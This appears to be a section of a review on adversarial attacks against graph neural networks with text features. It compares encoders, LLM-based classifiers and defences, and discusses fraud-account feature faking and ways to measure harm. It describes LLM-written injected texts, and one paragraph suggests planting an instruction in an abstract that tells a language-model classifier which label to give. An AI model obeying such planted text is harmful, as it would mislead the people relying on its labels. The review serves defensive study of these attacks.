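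## When the defender chooses the encoder and the classifier

The texts in the previous section did most of their damage when the victim encoded them as the attacker expected. A real defender can use a different encoder, or replace the graph neural network with a language model that classifies the papers from their text. Even if the attack still works, the attacker may not control the features that matter, and a wrong label may not harm anyone.

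### The same text under another encoder

Lei and colleagues tested a change of encoder by keeping the links and the abstracts that Llama had written for the word-frequency attack, but encoding the abstracts with GTR instead of the bag of words. With one linking method on Cora, the change raised a GCN's accuracy under attack from 48.32% to 78.15%. On ogbn-arxiv, with the linking method that did the most damage under the bag of words, accuracy rose from 53.95% to 65.12%.

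The accuracies in the table are averages over the four linking methods used on ogbn-arxiv and the five used on the other datasets. The last column is the random-link baseline.

| Dataset | Bag of words, clean | Bag of words, attacked | GTR, clean | GTR, attacked | GTR, random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.5% | 47.1% | 87.2% | 79.2% | 82.9% |
| CiteSeer | 75.9% | 49.0% | 75.9% | 68.7% | 75.1% |
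| PubMed | 86.4% | 45.6% | 87.9% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 71.9% | 60.8% | 72.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |

About a fifth of the damage carried over to GTR on Cora, a quarter on CiteSeer, and half or slightly more on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. Random links account for much of the remaining damage on Cora and ogbn-arxiv, but for little of it on PubMed, where the GCN still lost 21 points. Inverted texts also did a lot of damage on PubMed, even though they barely matched their intended vectors, so a GCN with GTR features may be sensitive there to almost any unusual neighbour.

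The attack loses so much of its effect because, in the margin formula, an injected paper's influence depends on x · d, and a new encoder changes both the paper's vector x and the class-weight difference d. The attacker chose words with large entries in the old d. GTR represents what the whole abstract is about, and Llama had worked those words into a fairly coherent paper on machine learning. The attack keeps some effect if the words also move the abstract's topic towards the wrong class.

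The links are also tuned to the bag-of-words encoder. ATDGIA was the most damaging linking method on Cora under that encoder, reducing accuracy to 35.3%. Under GTR, accuracy with ATDGIA was 83.8%, slightly higher than with random links. Requiring more words per paper did not help the attacker either, as average accuracy on Cora under GTR stayed between 78.3% and 79.2% for requirements of 30 to 100 words.

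Inverted text, by contrast, was weaker under the bag of words. On Cora, it lowered accuracy to 66.70% under GTR, the encoder it was written for, but only to 84.85% under the bag of words. (An appendix gives the GTR figure as 65.67%.) The bag-of-words vocabulary contains only frequent words from real papers, so the encoder discards most of a garbled text and leaves a nearly empty row. Such a row adds little to its neighbours' scores, and the accuracy was almost the same as with random links.

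Inverted text did not transfer to a similar encoder either. When Lei and colleagues encoded it with Sentence-BERT, another language model that produces dense vectors, accuracy was 85.07%. The word-frequency texts lowered accuracy further, to 80.39%. This second figure may be unreliable, because its table repeats the inversion attack's results in the rows for the other two encoders, which looks like a copying error.

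Keeping the choice of encoder secret measurably helps the defender if the attacker must write the texts before learning it. With the linking method quoted above, a defender who always uses GTR on Cora gets 78.2% against word-frequency texts but only 66.7% against inverted ones. A defender who picks GTR with probability 0.76 and the bag of words otherwise can expect about 71% against either. This calculation covers only these two kinds of text. An attacker might do better with texts optimised for both encoders at once, which Lei and colleagues do not test.

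### Another network, or no network

The defender can also keep the encoder and change the classifier. GraphSAGE (2017) keeps a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours' features, so bad neighbours have less influence. Under the word-frequency attack with bag-of-words features, it averaged 56.1% on Cora and 59.3% on PubMed, 9 and 14 points above the GCN. Under the inverted-text attack on PubMed, it averaged 81.6%, compared with 65.4% for the GCN. A graph attention network was only about 2 points better than the GCN under the word-frequency attack.

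The defender can make a larger change by having a language model assign the labels. Lei and colleagues used a method from the 2023 study by Chen, Mao and colleagues. The prompt contains the task and the target paper's text, and may also include texts sampled from the paper's neighbours. The few-shot version adds labelled examples, which the zero-shot version omits. For each dataset, Lei and colleagues used the strongest version of the word-frequency attack.

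| Dataset | Prompt | Clean, with neighbours | Attacked, with neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | zero-shot | 78.64% | 74.81% | 67.90% |
| Cora | few-shot | 79.51% | 72.71% | 66.54% |
| CiteSeer | zero-shot | 69.18% | 67.71% | 59.53% |
| CiteSeer | few-shot | 73.90% | 68.44% | 66.67% |
| PubMed | zero-shot | 89.80% | 89.30% | 89.80% |
| PubMed | few-shot | 84.50% | 80.20% | 80.00% |

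The attack lowered the language model's accuracy by 0.5 to 6.8 points, compared with almost 40 for an average attack on the GCN on Cora. The zero-shot drop on PubMed amounts to 5 of the 1,000 sampled papers, which could easily be chance.

The last column shows a fallback classifier that reads only the target's own text. Injected papers cannot influence it, so its accuracy is the same with and without an attack. Lei and colleagues call it a practical limit on what injection can achieve, because a defender who does worse than this can always stop using the neighbours. On PubMed, switching to the zero-shot fallback loses no accuracy. On Cora, switching loses 10.7 points with the zero-shot version and 13.0 with the few-shot version, and on CiteSeer it loses 9.7 and 7.2. On both Cora and CiteSeer, ignoring the neighbours lowers accuracy more than the attack did, so a defender who already uses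 a language model should keep using them.

The limit also assumes that the defender notices the attack. A defender who does not would have to use the safer classifier all the time and accept its lower accuracy on clean data. If the Cora graph is under attack for a share p of the time, a GCN with bag-of-words features averages 86.5 − 39.4p percent accuracy, and the zero-shot language model with neighbours averages 78.6 − 3.8p percent. The language model is better only if p exceeds about 22%. Against these particular texts, changing the encoder is better than switching to the language model, because a GCN with GTR features is more accurate both with and without the attack.

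These tests probably understate the risk to a language-model classifier, because the attacker did not write the texts for one. An attacker who expected a language model to read the neighbours could add an instruction to an abstract telling the model which label to give. This attack would not be based on FGSM, and neither the sparsity budget nor the use rate would measure it.

### Choosing text by similarity instead of gradients

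Later attacks removed some of the dependence on one encoder's words. Lyu and colleagues, whose attack the previous section mentioned briefly, call it ATAG-LLM. The attacker sees the graph and the texts but has labels for only 10% of the test nodes, none for the training nodes, and no access to the victim's weights. The attack is evasion by injection, with one link per injected node, and proceeds as follows:

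1. The attacker trains a small GCN on the available labels and uses GNNExplainer, a method for finding what a network's prediction depends on, to estimate how important each nearby node is to the target.
2. GPT-4o mini writes candidate texts under three kinds of prompt. The first asks for something unlike the target, the second adds examples to imitate and to avoid, and the third asks for a blend of the examples to imitate. All three require a text on the dataset's general topic.
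3. The attacker encodes the six candidates and keeps the one with the lowest similarity score, (1 − λ) cos(xₒ, xₐ) + λ Σᵢ wᵢ cos(xᵢ, xₐ), where xₒ is the target's vector, xₐ the candidate's, wᵢ the importance of neighbour i, and λ = 0.1.

Lyu and colleagues tested it on two graphs of Amazon products, Books-History and Fitness-small, which link products that customers often buy or view together. The table shows the share of targets misclassified with 10 injected nodes per target. The victim had classified all targets correctly before the attack.

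| Attack | Books, GCN | Books, EGNNGuard | Fitness, GCN | Fitness, EGNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA (vectors) | 42.7% | 18.3% | 40.9% | 4.8% |
| G2A2C (vectors) | 30.4% | 27.5% | 59.4% | 29.7% |
| Word-frequency text | 19.6% | 13.9% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Unguided text on the topic | 30.9% | 40.0% | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| ATAG-LLM | 33.3% | 40.1% | 85.8% | 91.5% |

These results make EGNNGuard look less robust than it did earlier, when it kept about 80% accuracy on Cora against word-frequency texts of average density. Here it did worse than the plain GCN against ATAG-LLM, and even against text that a language model wrote with only the topic as guidance. One likely reason is that the victim model took BERT vectors as input. These tend to be fairly similar even for unrelated texts, so EGNNGuard's similarity cut-off may remove few of the injected links. The comparison also doesn't isolate the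 effect of the filter, because EGNNGuard had three layers and the GCN had two.

Selecting the text carefully helped a great deal on Fitness-small but hardly at all on Books-History, where unguided text was about as effective. The number of injected nodes matters too. By the published edge counts, an average product has about 8 links in Fitness-small and 17 in Books-History, so 10 new neighbours outnumber the real ones only in Fitness-small. In Lei and colleagues' tests on Cora, each target paper received only one or two injected neighbours on average.

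ATAG-LLM also depends partly on direct links to the target. When Lyu and colleagues prohibited these links, its success against the GCN with 10 injected nodes fell to 43.5% on Fitness-small and 20.3% on Books-History. They report results for only one text encoder, BERT, so their results do not show that changing the encoder is no longer a good defence.

### Searching with queries

Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026), in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, attack networks whose features come from a large language model. Gradients do not help their attacker, who sees only the victim's predicted probabilities. GraphTextack is a poisoning attack that injects nodes before training and searches for good ones by imitating evolution. Each candidate consists of a set of links and a class. The search scores the candidates, keeps the best, combines their links, changes some at random and repeats. The score is

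α · (average change in confidence within two links) + β · (PageRank of the injected node),

which rewards nodes that disturb their surroundings and occupy a central position.

The attack gives each injected node the features of a real node from the chosen class instead of writing new text. A real text with the right vector therefore already exists, although a defender could look for duplicates. Copying also makes the attack less dependent on the encoder than one built from selected words. If an attacker copies an abstract about genetic algorithms and links it to papers about neural networks, any good encoder will still represent it as a paper on genetic algorithms.

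The table shows the victim's accuracy with an injection budget of 5%, presumably of the graph's nodes. The victim, One-for-all, encodes the texts with a language model and feeds the resulting vectors to a graph neural network. "Preferential" is a simple rule based on a model in which new nodes tend to link to well-connected ones.

| Dataset | Clean | Preferential | Word-frequency attack | GraphTextack |
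|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 72.4% | 65.8% | 62.0% |
| PubMed | 71.7% | 51.0% | 43.1% | 42.1% |
| WikiCS | 76.3% | 70.0% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| ogbn-products (subset) | 83.5% | 75.3% | 71.8% | 69.1% |

GraphTextack did the most damage of the three on four of the five graphs. But the older word-frequency attack, which relies on a surrogate, was within 4 points of it on every graph and did slightly more damage on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles.

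The number of injected nodes explains much of the apparent contradiction with the poor transfer described above. In this study, the victim lost 4.6 points on Cora when the word-frequency attack had a 1% budget, 11.3 with 3% and 15.2 with 5%. Lei and colleagues injected 2.2% and found a loss of 8.0 points under GTR, between the first two figures. Language-model features therefore reduce the damage per injected node, but an attacker who can add more nodes can compensate. The comparison is rough because one attack is poisoning and the other evasion, and the networks differ.

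The simple linking rule also did well, accounting for 20.7 of the 29.6 points of accuracy that GraphTextack removed on PubMed. In an ablation on WikiCS with the same budget, dropping the PageRank term raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 62.0%, which is less than the variation between runs. Dropping the confidence term raised it to 66.8%.

Ma, Trivedi and Koutra call their threat model realistic. It is realistic in that the attacker adds nodes and leaves existing ones alone, but the queries it requires are less plausible. To score a candidate, the attacker needs the victim's confidence for every node within two links, on a graph that already contains the candidate. On a live service, this would mean adding and removing many trial nodes and reading the exact probabilities each time. Because the attack happens before training, the attacker also has to query an earlier version of the model and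 hope that the retrained one behaves similarly.

### Poisoned texts and poisoned links

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) reports the broadest test of language-model features. It combines eight ways of producing such features with three networks (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE), for 24 victim models in total, and compares them with the same networks on older features such as bags of words. The attacker has the graph, the texts and some of the labels, but does not know the victim's design or weights. Six attacks change links, and three change the texts of training nodes by adding typos, replacing words or paraphrasing sentences.

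The reported drops in accuracy are relative, meaning the loss is divided by the clean accuracy. For the older features, the worst drop was 7.93% under the paraphrasing attack and 15.49% under Mettack, an attack that changed links equal in number to 20% of the graph's edges. These maxima come from different datasets and networks, but Mettack did more damage in both cases. The 7.93% drop was for the GCN on Tape-arxiv23, where Mettack caused a drop of 11.59%. The 15.49% drop was for the GAT on PubMed, where paraphrasing caused a drop of only 0.27%.

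Some textual changes improved the victim model's accuracy. With features from the language model ModernBERT, typos raised GraphSAGE's accuracy on Cora by 3.44% in relative terms. Ma, Wang and Yan suggest that mild noise in the training texts can act as data augmentation, training the network not to rely on exact wording.

The conclusion that textual attacks are much weaker holds for the attacks tested, but the comparison is uneven. The textual attacks could alter only the training texts, which belonged to 10% of the nodes. They aimed to preserve the meaning of those texts and left every link unchanged. An injected paper adds both a text with a new meaning and links that carry it to chosen targets, so these results are weak evidence about the word-frequency attack or ATAG-LLM.

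Combining the two kinds of change did more damage in most cases. On PubMed, a GCN with features from the encoder E5-Large had 84.71% accuracy under Mettack alone and 77.08% when the attacker also paraphrased the training texts. With the older features, the same addition lowered accuracy less, from 74.12% to 73.39%, but accuracy was still below that with E5-Large.

That pattern is common in the study. Language-model features usually gave higher accuracy under attack, partly because they gave higher accuracy before it. Ma, Wang and Yan attribute the advantage to vectors that separate the classes more clearly, which in the linear picture means an attack has larger margins to overcome. But the choice of language model matters. Under Mettack on PubMed, a GCN had an accuracy of 73.05% with LLaMA-2 features and 74.12% with the older features, and its relative drop was also larger with LLaMA-2. Under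 paraphrasing on PubMed, a GAT with ModernBERT features lost 9.18%, more than the older features lost anywhere.

Language models may also have seen the standard datasets during training. To test whether this mattered, Ma, Wang and Yan included Tape-arxiv23, a graph of papers from 2023 or later, and trained E5-Large on varying amounts of test data. More leaked data raised accuracy under attack but left the relative drop largely unchanged, and the advantage over the older features persisted without leakage. The same concern applies to the 89.8% that a language model scored on PubMed without neighbours. Lei and colleagues report no equivalent check, so a defender with new documents should not count on being able to ignore neighbours without losing accuracy.

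### Which features an attacker can set

Arguments for feature attacks, including that of Xu and colleagues, often start from social media users, who write their own posts and profiles. How hard an attribute is to fake depends more on who records it than on the attribute itself, so the objection that some attributes, such as age, are hard to fake holds only in some settings. Anyone can type a false birth year into a profile, but it is much harder to deceive a bank that checks passports.

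| Feature | Who determines it | What a false value takes |
|---|---|---|
| Profile text, posts, product descriptions, abstracts | The user | Writing it |
| Stated age, job or location | The user, if nobody checks | Typing it |
| Transaction frequency, number of reviews | The user's recorded behaviour | Making transactions or reviews, perhaps between one's own accounts |
| Age of the account | The platform | Waiting, or buying an old account |
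| Verified date of birth, credit history | A third party | Forgery or a stolen identity |

The standard text datasets belong in the first row. Results on them therefore support the claim that users write their own features, but are weak evidence about a fraud detector that relies on the features in the last three rows.

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fraudster usually cannot alter an existing user's features, such as transaction frequency, but can open fake accounts that imitate normal customers and make transactions with the target account. A fake account still has to build up a plausible history, however. Their own attack, TEANI, adds features to an injected node one at a time and learns from how much each raises the victim model's loss on the target. They tested it on Cora, CiteSeer and Cora-ML,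 where adding a feature takes no effort, whereas a fraudster who wants a bank account to show "40 transactions a month" has to at least make those transactions.

FGSM is weaker when the attacker can change only some of the features. In the linear network, the gain from a step is proportional to ε Σ|dᵢ|, summed over the features the attacker can change. With d = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, as before, this is 0.10 when the attacker can change all three features and 0.04 when the defender verifies the first one. A defender who knows which features are hard to fake can make the network rely on them more, although this may reduce accuracy on clean data.

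The attacker's access to links needs the same scrutiny. Ma, Wang and Yan note that privacy rules often hide friendship links from outsiders, while usernames and profile descriptions are easier to obtain. An attacker may therefore be able to write any profile but not know which accounts to connect it to. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra also acknowledge that controlling both the text and the links of new nodes may be unrealistic in some fields.

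### Counting losses instead of labels

The studies in this section describe harmful uses of these attacks but do not measure the harm. Ma, Wang and Yan give the example of a fraudulent seller who passes as legitimate, but test on citation networks and a graph of products sorted by category. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra mention fake products that distort recommendations and fraudulent papers that distort citation metrics. Their experiments, like those in the other studies, measure accuracy on public datasets.

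To measure harm, a study would have to follow the decisions. For each case i, let aᵢ be the action an organisation takes without the attack, aᵢ′ the action it takes under attack, and c(a, yᵢ) the cost of action a when the true state of affairs is yᵢ. The harm is then

Σᵢ [c(aᵢ′, yᵢ) − c(aᵢ, yᵢ)].

Suppose a bank loses £2,000 when it lets a fraudulent account operate and £50 when it freezes an honest one. An attack that hides three fraudulent accounts costs £6,000. An attack that gets 20 honest accounts frozen costs £1,000, though it causes almost seven times as many wrong labels. If a human reviewer catches all three hidden accounts, the bank loses only the reviewer's time to the first attack.

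Such a study would also need to record how long the attack goes unnoticed, since an error that lasts an hour may do much less harm than one that lasts a year. It would need to count the attacker's expenses, because nobody is likely to run 400 fake accounts if they cost more than they bring in. It would also need a comparison with random injected nodes, to separate the harm caused by optimised features from the harm that any large number of fake accounts would cause.

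Defences can also reduce accuracy, and this loss should be counted even if no attack occurs. On Cora's roughly 812 test papers, the word-frequency attack caused the zero-shot language model to make about 31 extra errors, while ignoring all neighbours as a defence would cause about 87.
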